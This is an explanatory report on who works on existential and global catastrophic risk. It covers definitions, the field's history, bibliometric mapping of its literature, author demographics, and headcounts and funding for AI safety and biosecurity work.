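# Who works on existential risk: what surveys and affiliation records show about researchers' views and motives

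## What does it mean to work on existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who work on existential risk study these dangers or try to reduce them through policy advice or technical work. They focus mostly on nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions. The subject became a distinct academic field only in the early 2000s. It has few if any journals of its own, and many people who do relevant work would not call it existential risk work. Any claim about what existential risk researchers believe, or why they do this work, therefore depends on who is counted as one.

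### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group, or all of humankind) and by whether the victims could recover (endurable) or not (terminal). For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover.

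On this definition, people could survive an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists four kinds. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the height of its technological powers, perhaps because civilisation collapses and never recovers. In the third, flawed realisation, humanity reaches that height, but in a way that is irreparably bad. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, it reaches that height with good prospects but later loses them permanently. "Humanity" means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who had altered themselves until they no longer belonged to the human species would still count. Permanently preventing such alteration might itself be an existential catastrophe.

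Other definitions depend less on this vision of the future. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, describe common usage as extinction or something of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, define it as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, uses a narrower definition that includes only the potential for human extinction. A researcher who studies how a world dictatorship might become permanent therefore works on existential risk under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act's.

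A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme cases within this larger class, but they haven't agreed on how much harm counts as a global catastrophe. A 2008 web page, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, put the threshold somewhere between 10,000 deaths, which would be too few, and 10 million, which would be enough. Sundaram and Mani trace two later proposals. The Global Challenges Foundation suggested a tenth of the world's population in 2016, and the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues suggested a quarter in 2022, to mark off events without historical precedent. Covid-19 killed between about 7 million and perhaps 20 million people, depending on the count. The higher count would make it a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard, but it is far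 below a tenth of humanity, which is now about 800 million people. Whether an expert on ordinary influenza pandemics works on global catastrophic risk may therefore depend on the definition.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Models of climate and food production suggest that a large war of this kind could kill more than two billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity. Bostrom gave a nuclear exchange between these two countries as an example of something that is not an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. Billions of people would survive, along with most human knowledge. Bostrom wrote long before the recent famine estimates, and his classification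 depends on the judgement that the survivors would rebuild, so someone who doubted this would call the same war an existential risk.

### Three neighbouring ideas

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a key moral priority; strong forms make them the most important one. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows most clearly how this view relates to extinction. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference as the one between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, since the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the second war would rule out all of that future history. Anyone who agrees has a powerful reason to work against extinction, but people can do the same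 work without agreeing. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, bases the case for it on the harm that extinction would do to people who are alive when it happens. A longtermist may also choose to spend a career on improving political institutions or moral values rather than on preventing extinction.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. It has become one of the main sources of staff and money for existential risk work. But the movement first focused on global poverty and diseases such as malaria, and then took up the suffering of farmed animals, so someone can be an effective altruist without having anything to do with existential risk. The work doesn't depend on the movement either, since scientists were campaigning against nuclear war more than half a century before effective altruism took shape.

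Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, for example by slowing ageing or raising intelligence. Several founders of existential risk research held this view, and it gave them a particular reason to worry, because the biotechnology and machine intelligence that might deliver such a future might also destroy the species first. Transhumanism is therefore part of the field's history and of some founders' motives, but a person can want to prevent an engineered pandemic without wanting to become posthuman. Jehn and colleagues found a group of transhumanist writings among the publications that mention existential risks, but judged that transhumanism does not bear directly on understanding or managing those risks.

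### A short history

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), the standard account of how the field developed, divides its history up to 2020 into a prehistory and three "waves". The prehistory includes novelists such as Mary Shelley, whose *The Last Man* (1826) is about the sole survivor of a worldwide plague. After 1945 the main figures were scientists alarmed by their own discoveries. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and added its Doomsday Clock in 1947. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and their manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear disarmament. Rachel Carson warned about pesticides, and the Club of Rome about limits to growth. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and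 four colleagues modelled "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the planet.

These scientists usually took one hazard at a time and traced a single chain of causes, such as war, firestorms, soot and famine. Beard and Torres date the unified field to the 2002 paper, which Bostrom published while at Yale. The paper grouped all the hazards together and classified them by outcome. Beard and Torres identify transhumanism and a form of utilitarianism as the two moral commitments behind this first wave. On this form of utilitarianism, the world is better the more total well-being it contains, so the loss of a vast future population counts as an immense loss. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to its own website, the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008 and informally surveyed the participants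 there.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), published the same month, brought together 25 experts on subjects ranging from natural disasters and biological weapons to totalitarianism and artificial intelligence. The institute had practical reasons for putting such different dangers together. A large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with particles and disturb the climate, so researchers can use the same body of knowledge to study all three. Money and attention are also scarce, so somebody has to compare the risks before deciding where to spend them.

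The second wave came with effective altruism, which grew quickly after 2009. New institutes followed: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2018. Effective altruists choose between problems by asking how important each one is, how much progress is possible and how neglected it is. By these criteria, the risk that most deserves additional researchers or funding may not be the most likely one.

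Such reasoning helped the rise of AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned of this danger from early on. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction in rough order of probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public, and in 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe this century in *The Precipice*. Many effective altruists had by then made the control of advanced AI their priority, partly because far fewer people were working on it than on nuclear security or climate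 change.

Researchers in the third wave came from fields such as earth science, disaster studies and public policy. A 2018 paper from the Cambridge centre, for example, was written by a philosopher of science, an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a computational geneticist, a conservation biologist and a cosmologist. Third-wave researchers ask less about what might trigger a catastrophe and more about why a shock that one society absorbs would bring down another, and how failures in food, energy or trade might spread. Many are not committed to maximising the value of the future, and some openly criticise the field's founding ideas.

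The waves trace the history of the field's ideas, so they can't be used to count how many researchers hold each view. Beard and Torres stress that no wave replaced the one before, that the waves are not cohesive social groups, and that many scholars have moved between them without noticing much change in their own thinking. They also write that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", are effective altruists with longtermist convictions. They give no count to support this, so it is an informed impression of the field around 2020 from two people who know it well. The starting date is also open to argument. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, tell the story through people who tried to avert nuclear, environmental and technological threats over the previous seventy-five years, most of them before Bostrom introduced the term "existential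 risk" in 2002.

### Three circles of people

The smallest group is the self-described field, made up of people who use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" for their work and belong to the institutes devoted to it. Sundaram and Mani observe that very few institutions anywhere use either term explicitly, and they found none in Asia or Africa that focuses explicitly on these risks. The Future of Humanity Institute, where much of the vocabulary developed, has since closed. The group is fairly close-knit and so small that one could almost list its members by name. The account of the three waves describes this same group.

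Some specialists in AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons share the aim of preventing worldwide catastrophe but may not use the vocabulary of existential risk. In biosecurity, for example, the term is "global catastrophic biological risks". Sundaram and Mani cite a definition based on whether a disaster would be beyond the collective power of governments and companies to control, rather than on a number of deaths. Public institutions also mostly divide the work by type of hazard. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention bans biological weapons whether they could kill a few people or a billion, so a diplomat who strengthens the treaty reduces both dangers.

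Including these specialists makes the group larger and more varied, but its boundary is unclear because membership depends on purpose. Two engineers may do the same work on making an AI system reliable, one out of fear that people will lose control of such systems and the other to give customers a better product. Only the first belongs in the group, and a job title or published paper may not show which engineer that is.

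The widest circle contains scientists whose findings matter to the study of existential risk but who do not see themselves as part of the field. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez published the hypothesis that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sun. They were studying the distant past, but Beard and Torres credit their work with helping to prompt research on nuclear winter. Volcanologists, epidemiologists and crop modellers contribute knowledge in the same way today. Jehn and colleagues, who reviewed publications that use the field's terms, point out that the relevant literature is much larger than the part that names these risks. By this definition, whole departments of ordinary science work on existential risk, and there is little reason to expect their members to share a view about the far future, or even to have one.

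Some people move between these circles. Sagan was a planetary scientist before he campaigned against nuclear war, and the cosmologist Martin Rees, who co-wrote the 2018 Cambridge paper, had already written a popular book on whether humanity would survive the century. Most of the confusion about the field comes from applying a finding about one circle to another. Even if most staff at the dedicated institutes were longtermists, most biosecurity experts might not be.

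Publication records, staff and funding records, and surveys each cover a different part of this population. Publication records show who writes about these risks using the field's own terms and whose work they build on, but they miss much of what circulates only in reports, online forums and shared documents. Staff and funding records show where people work and who pays them, including people who publish nothing. Surveys show what people say about their own beliefs and motives, but only for people who receive the survey and choose to answer it.

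## Who publishes research on existential and global catastrophic risk?

A small number of people write regularly in the academic literature on existential and global catastrophic risk, and a much larger number do so once or occasionally. Most of them work in the United States or the United Kingdom, and about three quarters are men. The best evidence for this comes from Jehn and colleagues, who tried to map all published work that uses the field's own terms.

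### Mapping the literature

A search on 3 July 2024 used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications with roughly the same scope as the commercial catalogues Scopus and Web of Science. It found 3,437 documents with "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title, the abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, the full text. Many had nothing to do with the fate of humanity, because people often write about an existential risk to a patient or an industry. The term "global catastrophic risk" is rarely used outside the field.

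Jehn and colleagues used reference lists to separate the relevant documents from the rest. They measured bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. This assumes that people who work on the same problem tend to build on the same earlier research. Some works are so famous that people cite them whatever their subject, so the team also used "fractional counting", which gives a shared reference less weight the more documents in the collection cite it.

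In an invented example, paper A argues that preventing extinction should be a global priority, paper B describes how an AI system might escape human control, and paper C estimates how much grain would survive a nuclear winter. All three cite a book that 100 documents in the collection cite. A and B also cite a report on AI accidents that no other document cites. Each shared reference counts for one divided by the number of documents that cite it, so the book adds 0.01 to every link and the report adds 0.5 to the link between A and B. The link between A and B is therefore 0.51, while C's links to A and B are 0.01 each. If every shared reference counted equally, the link between A and B would be only twice as strong as either paper's link to C.

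A document's total link strength is the sum of its links to everything else in the collection. Paper C shares the book with 99 other documents, so if it shares nothing else, its total is 99 × 0.01, or 0.99. Jehn and colleagues dropped every document with a total below two, so they would have dropped C, although nuclear winter is a standard example of a global catastrophe. (A and B reach only 1.49 from these two works, but papers in an active field usually share many more references.)

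The program VOSviewer then sorted the connected documents into clusters whose members are linked more strongly to each other than to other documents. The team discarded any cluster with five or fewer documents. Each of the nine read the titles and abstracts and independently described every cluster. The group then voted out eight clusters that a majority thought irrelevant, including papers that used "existential risk" in connection with a person's illness. They divided up the remaining clusters, read the most cited and best connected documents in each, and removed three more clusters, all small and with very little relevant material. They kept ten clusters with 1,105 documents, about a third of what the search had found.

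The team mostly accepted or rejected whole clusters, so some irrelevant papers remain in the final set. It also lacks some relevant ones. Roughly half of the 3,437 documents had no real connection to the main group, sometimes only because OpenAlex had a faulty reference list. The team checked these by hand and discussed the relevant ones in the review, but its figures for authors and gender cover only the clusters. Those figures leave out many books and work by some of the field's harshest critics. In a 2021 paper that was left out, Cremer and Kemp accuse existential risk researchers of relying too much on technological fixes and call for a more diverse field. Kemp is also one of the review's nine authors.

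All nine had worked or published on these risks before. This helped them spot papers that used the terms in another sense, but it also meant that members of the field decided what counts as part of it. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, who were found to have published the most, commented on earlier drafts, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of existential risk work, paid for the research. In the open peer review of Jehn and colleagues' paper, an anonymous referee called the methods solid but noted that they involve much "subjective" judgement, so another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. The code and data are public, so others can test a different definition of the field.

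### How much research is there?

Jehn and colleagues found that the literature on existential and global catastrophic risk grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, the last full year before their search. The number dipped in 2020, although scientific output as a whole did not. Because only the cluster on pandemics grew that year, Jehn and colleagues suggest that Covid-19 drew researchers away from other risks, either into pandemic research or out of academic work for a time.

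Searches of other catalogues find far fewer documents. Sundaram and Mani looked for the same two phrases in publications up to 2024. In Scopus they found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", and in Web of Science 244 and 76. The Scopus results total at most 586 documents, about a sixth of the number from OpenAlex. Much of the gap probably comes from OpenAlex's full-text search, which picks up papers that mention either phrase only in passing. The Scopus results also rise steeply from around 2010, so the growth doesn't depend on the choice of catalogue.

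It may depend on the choice of words. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2020) describes a bibliography that a team at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk built in another way. In 2017 the team searched Scopus for about thirty terms, including "human extinction", "doomsday" and "end of the world". Volunteers then used the titles and abstracts to mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant. A relevant publication had to be about a risk of at least about 10 million deaths, but it did not have to use the field's vocabulary. Research on the probability of an asteroid strike that could kill everyone would qualify, but geological evidence of a past strike would not, so this rule puts the Alvarezes' research on the extinction of the dinosaurs outside the field.

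The curve that Shackelford and colleagues fitted to their yearly counts gives roughly 100 relevant publications for 2010, while the later review has about 10 for that year. The true number in their dataset would be higher, because the volunteers had not yet assessed a fifth of the search results. So a good deal of research on these dangers already existed in 2010, and part of the fifteenfold growth since then may just reflect wider use of two phrases, one of which only came into use in 2008. Jehn and colleagues correctly point out that both datasets show an upward trend, but the datasets don't support the same estimate of how fast the research itself has grown.

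The volunteers also disagreed a lot about which publications belong in the bibliography, though they agreed much more about which to leave out. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, and at least one person had marked 2,313 of these as relevant. Of the 5,961 publications that at least two people had assessed, 1,722 had at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 had two or more. Votes on those 1,722 were split roughly evenly between including and excluding them.

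Some of the disagreement may come from inexperience, since anyone could take part. Shackelford and colleagues recruited people through social media and a Cambridge conference, and warn that the group may not represent the field. But 19 people did most of the work, making at least 500 assessments each, and eight of them were from the Cambridge centre. The researchers also asked volunteers to skip a publication if they were unsure about it. The disagreement seems more likely to come from the field having no clear boundary, and a count of its literature could easily be twice or half as large depending on who classifies the publications.

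### What do they write about?

These are the ten clusters that Jehn and colleagues kept.

| Cluster | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, arguments for giving these risks priority, how to estimate the chance of rare events, space settlement |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control over advanced AI, military uses, nearer-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | How warming could lead to global catastrophe, security, the dangers of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet |
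| Governance | International rules and institutions for global risks, again with much on reflecting sunlight |
| Pandemics | Preparedness, lessons from Covid-19, diseases that spread from animals |
| Transhumanism | Human enhancement and whether it would raise or lower the risks |
| Global resilience and food security | How to feed people if the sky darkens or power grids fail, island refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Disasters that set off other disasters, supply chains, crisis planning |
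| Reasoning and risk | Psychological biases, public perception, the influence of science fiction |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, its possible misuse, attempts to foresee new technologies |

About a quarter of the publications in a typical year are about AI, and climate change is a close second. Up to 2010, most papers were on Foundations and Governance. Research on food security began only in 2015.

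Jehn and colleagues trace the emphasis on AI to the interests of early researchers. A second referee objected to their first version of this claim because the 2002 paper that introduced existential risk has only one paragraph on AI, and the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks has only one chapter. The referee thought that researchers turned to AI later, after studying existential risk more. As a compromise, Jehn and colleagues wrote in the published version that AI was already prominent in early work and became more so later. In either case, AI became the largest subject before the recent surge of public interest could have much affected the figures, which stop in mid-2024.

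The size of a cluster doesn't show how many people are worried about its subject. The AI cluster includes papers that reject the case for existential risk from AI, and others about how AI can help analyse data. Most papers in the Pandemics cluster use "existential risk" loosely, to mean something very dangerous. In the Climate change cluster, only two documents discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be. So a keyword search counts some people as existential risk authors who have never considered whether humanity might die out.

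Transhumanism has its own cluster, which Jehn and colleagues attribute partly to the transhumanist links of early researchers such as Bostrom. The method also contributes, because philosophers who write about human enhancement answer one another and cite the same few works, so their papers form a tight group. Much of the cluster follows from Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's argument that people should use biology to make themselves more moral, if that ever becomes possible, because human psychology contributes to many of the dangers. Other authors reply with practical or moral objections. One paper argues that longer lives, a common transhumanist aim, could make global catastrophe more likely by increasing the population. The cluster also contains papers on biological risk that aren't about transhumanism, and some irrelevant papers. The cluster is evidence of a debate about enhancement,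 but it doesn't show how many existential risk researchers are transhumanists.

Nuclear war, by contrast, has no cluster. Researchers have studied it since 1945 and have their own literature, with strong connections to climate science. They don't need the newer vocabulary and rarely cite the works that introduced it, so most of their papers either don't appear in the search or are dropped because they share too few references with the other papers. A few do link to the rest. In the food security cluster, nuclear war is mostly the reason for asking how survivors could eat. The search even missed a paper by the review's lead author, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because it uses neither search phrase. The map also has few documents on asteroids or the collapse of ecosystems, and none that approach war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk.

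Diplomats have a very different emphasis. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Boyd and Wilson, which found that 69 per cent of the mentions of dangers that could end humanity in the United Nations digital library were about nuclear war. CSER, the Cambridge centre, has a differently designed bibliography on its website, where assessors file publications on nuclear weapons and nuclear winter under "war or terrorism", one of ten categories of risk. Transhumanism is only a small part of "other science or technology". The ten clusters show that nuclear specialists are largely absent from the self-described field, so findings about that field are weak evidence about them. The clusters don't show that the people who work to prevent catastrophe care more about human enhancement than about nuclear war.

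The volunteers seem to have been less sure about war as well. Shackelford and colleagues found that agreement was 74 per cent for publications on biotechnology, against an average of 56 per cent for publications with at least one vote for relevance. Agreement was also above average for AI, climate change, natural pandemics and threats from space, but did not differ significantly from the average for war and terrorism, ecosystem failure and volcanoes. Shackelford and colleagues worried that researchers might come to treat some risks as the core of the subject and marginalise others.

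### Regular and occasional authors

Jehn and colleagues found that Baum and Denkenberger had published the most documents. Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and dominates the Foundations cluster. Denkenberger founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to prevent mass starvation after a global catastrophe. Many of the other most prolific authors also write about food security. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book with Bostrom, has published a lot in both the Foundations and AI clusters.

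A small group wrote most of the documents in the Foundations cluster, and authorship is even more concentrated in the food security cluster. In the other eight, the work is spread over many people who appear once or seldom. One report in the Climate change cluster, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has 27 authors. A list of everyone in the clusters would count each of them the same as a philosopher with ten papers on the definition of existential risk, so it would consist largely of occasional contributors, even though the regular ones set out the main ideas.

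The reference lists also suggest that many authors are only slightly connected to the core. The Foundations papers share the most references with those on AI and climate change, and they have close ties with the food security papers, which grew directly out of them. Each of the remaining clusters has more in common with another cluster than with Foundations. In many disciplines, authors raise existential risk as a point for discussion and then write about something else. The clusters don't share a journal either. *Futures*, one of the journals that appear most often, publishes work from the Foundations cluster, while *AI & Society* publishes work on AI and on reasoning about risk.

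The reviewers judge Bostrom, Toby Ord and Ćirković the three most influential authors, based on citations and the catalogue's own relevance scores. Of the three, they name only Ćirković among the most prolific as well. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than the 2002 paper, the 2008 book or Ord's *The Precipice*. Coupling can produce odd results, such as placing *The Precipice*, a general book on existential risk, in the food security cluster.

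Many of the most prolific authors work, or used to work, at ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre or the former Future of Humanity Institute. The reviewers must have relied on their own knowledge of these people, because the catalogue mostly records universities and does not divide them into institutes or departments. A member of the Cambridge centre looks the same as any other Cambridge academic, and the independent institutes don't appear. Identifying institutes this way is easy for ten well-known researchers, but nobody has done it for all the authors, so the share of the literature that comes from dedicated institutes can't be calculated from the data.

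Much of the technical research on the safety of advanced AI is published on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex doesn't cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kirchner and others, which found that only a small fraction of this research had gone through academic channels. OpenAlex also leaves out the Effective Altruism Forum, which publishes a lot about catastrophic risks. AI is the biggest subject even without this material, and people who work on AI safety must make up a larger part of the field than their share of academic papers suggests. The same gap probably makes the connection with effective altruism look weaker than it is. Jehn and colleagues say that the two communities overlap, but a list of publications doesn't show by how much.

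### Countries and gender

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60 per cent of the publications. Many others came from Germany, Australia and Canada, and very few authors were from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Sundaram and Mani found a similar pattern in Scopus, where 64.8 per cent of the literature came from the United States and the United Kingdom, 38.8 per cent from other European countries, 3.6 per cent from South and Southeast Asia, 3.4 per cent from South America and 1.1 per cent from Africa. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because a paper with authors in two regions counts for both.

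The search methods account for some of this concentration. Both teams searched for two English phrases, so they would find a paper in Chinese or Spanish only if it also used one of the phrases in English. Sundaram and Mani call their analysis a crude one of the English-language literature. Their appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University among those mainly dedicated to existential and global catastrophic risks, although they write in the text that Asia has no institution with this explicit focus. The English-speaking share of the world's research on these dangers is therefore probably lower than 60 per cent. The figure is more believable for the self-described field, since its best-known institutes and almost all of its conferences are in the two countries. Jehn and colleagues think this concentration makes it hard for people elsewhere to start working on the subject.

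Jehn and colleagues used a program that guesses gender from first names to estimate that about 75 per cent of the authors are men. The program can be wrong about individuals, and it can't identify anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. These errors matter less for the overall estimate than for small differences between clusters. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman, a count that doesn't depend on the program.

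The imbalance is greatest in the food security cluster, where about 85 per cent of the authors are men. Foundations, AI and risk management are also heavily male, and only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology come close to equal numbers. Jehn and colleagues suggest several causes, including the field's roots in philosophy and in male-dominated sciences, closed professional networks and a lack of women in senior positions, but they tested none of them. The differences between clusters fit the idea that the gender balance in existential risk research reflects that of the disciplines it draws on. Because of these differences, the result of any study also depends on where its sample comes from. The two clusters that a few regular authors dominate are both mostly male, so a sample from the field's best-known institutes could easily contain a smaller share of women than the literature as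 a whole.

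## Where do they work, what are their backgrounds and who pays them?

Most people whose main job is to prevent an existential catastrophe work on AI. A 2025 count found about 1,100 people working on AI safety, more than half of them at non-profits and small companies rather than at universities, government bodies or the large AI developers. About 160 people work full-time on biological threats to human survival. Much of the field's money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

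### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. McAleese estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) in technical AI safety, such as testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour or working out what goes on inside them. Another 500 did non-technical work, such as policy research and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 400 in total, three quarters of them technical. Other estimates from that time, which McAleese collected in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), mostly fell between 100 and 300.

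To make the new count, McAleese drew up a list of organisations with the help of web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety. Team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research all informed the estimates, but the final number for each organisation was what McAleese called an "intuitive guess". The list has 67 active technical organisations and nearly 50 non-technical ones. By type of employer, the full-time equivalents divide roughly like this:

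| Employer | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 90 | 20 |
| Government bodies | 50 | 85 |
| Universities | 130 | 55 |
| Other non-profits and companies | 330 | 330 |

The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest employer on the list, with 75 full-time equivalents across both kinds of work. The European AI Office has 50. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a think tank called the Centre for the Governance of AI have 40 each.

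Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One wrote that Google DeepMind's technical safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 on the list. McAleese had counted only teams whose research suggested that they worked full-time on technical safety, and agreed that many other employees might work on it some of the time. Olson (2026), a newspaper columnist, gave a much higher total of 373 people in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, but wrote that the people responsible for making AI safe might still fit on a single transatlantic flight. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25. Olson did not define a safety role, so the total may include people who deal with abusive content as well as those who study loss of control.

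The list also misses people at universities. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 full-time equivalents, compared with 10 on the list, and said that many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the term. Several Chinese groups were missing too. The researcher suggested calling the result the number of people at AI safety organisations, which more accurately describes what McAleese measured.

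Some of the non-technical figures are probably too high. The list includes 25 full-time equivalents at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was directly relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. The list also includes bodies such as the European AI Office and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which deal with many effects of AI besides catastrophe, so a count of only the people trying to prevent a worldwide disaster would exclude some of their staff.

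Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up since the 2022 post, and inferred that the new total might also be too low, with the true number 50 to 100 per cent higher. For technical work, that would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 full-time equivalents. But part of the upward revision came from a change in method. The 2022 model assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 model assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff every year since it began, so Google DeepMind is shown with 30 technical safety researchers as early as 2010. This change raises the estimates for past years but isn't evidence that the present total is too low.

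Errors in the headcounts also affect the estimate of growth. McAleese found that technical staff had grown by 21 per cent a year since 2010, doubling in a little under four years. The early figures may be too high, as one reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the model's estimate is about 50. If so, the real growth was faster. The rise from 400 to 1,100 since 2022, however, overstates growth because the newer list includes organisations that the older one had overlooked.

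80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, has published several estimates. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from January 2023, estimated that about 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. It also estimated, with little confidence, that about 800 more worked in complementary roles. The organisation's later *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* put the number working on AI alignment and control (roughly, making AI systems pursue the right goals and keeping them in check if they don't) at around 1,000. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, also written for 80,000 Hours, estimated that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, including the danger that a small group might use it to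 seize power. So 1,000 is a reasonable figure for people who work on keeping AI under control, and a few thousand for a broader field.

The 2025 count is already out of date, and there is no equally detailed one for 2026. McAleese listed Redwood Research, a technical non-profit, with ten full-time equivalents, but it has since received more than $70 million to expand over two years. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to complete fellowships in technical AI safety during 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80 per cent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but less prestigious programmes may place a smaller share. Employers are short of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, so the number of fellows is a poor guide to how many will get jobs.

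### How many work on other risks?

The figure of about 160 people in biosecurity covers those who work full-time to reduce the risk that a biological disaster ends humanity. It excludes people whose work helps only indirectly, but includes everyone at organisations devoted to the problem, even staff who care more about ordinary pandemics. Only about ten people work full-time on preventing the creation of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules that could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

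This is a tiny part of biosecurity. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the United States is spending about $27 billion on biodefence in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019. An April 2024 estimate put worldwide spending on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks at around $130 billion. Little of this money is aimed specifically at the very worst pandemics, but many of the people it pays do work that would help in one. For example, a vaccine researcher at a public health agency might save more lives in such a pandemic than some of the 160.

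The two counts suggest that about seven people work in AI safety for every one in biosecurity, but they were made using different criteria. The biosecurity count used a strict test of purpose, while McAleese included whole organisations with broad interests and missed many individuals. The ratio is still accurate enough to show that AI safety is several times larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that many other risks each have tens of people working on them.

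Nuclear risk is hard to include in this comparison because there seems to be no similar headcount for it. Counting people at organisations devoted to existential risk would miss most nuclear specialists, as the publication searches did. The philanthropic budgets below are a better guide to how much attention private donors give nuclear war, though they leave out government-funded work.

### Openings, closures and movement

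Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after a little over 18 years. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. Its funders had included Elon Musk, the insurer Amlin, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. In 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years.

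The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the Oxford institute and became independent before the institute closed. It now has one of the largest non-technical teams on McAleese's list. McAleese lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical research as ending in 2024, the same year the Oxford institute closed, and counts the organization as an advocacy group from then on.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk remains at Cambridge and still studies a wide range of dangers, including climate change, biological weapons and AI. In 2016 it launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as a separate centre for AI. McAleese gives the older centre only three full-time equivalents, but that figure covers only its work on AI governance. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and ALLFED are independent of any university, which protects them from the kind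 of dispute that ended the Oxford institute but leaves them more exposed to changes in donors' priorities. Both of them and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk are small compared with the newer AI safety organisations.

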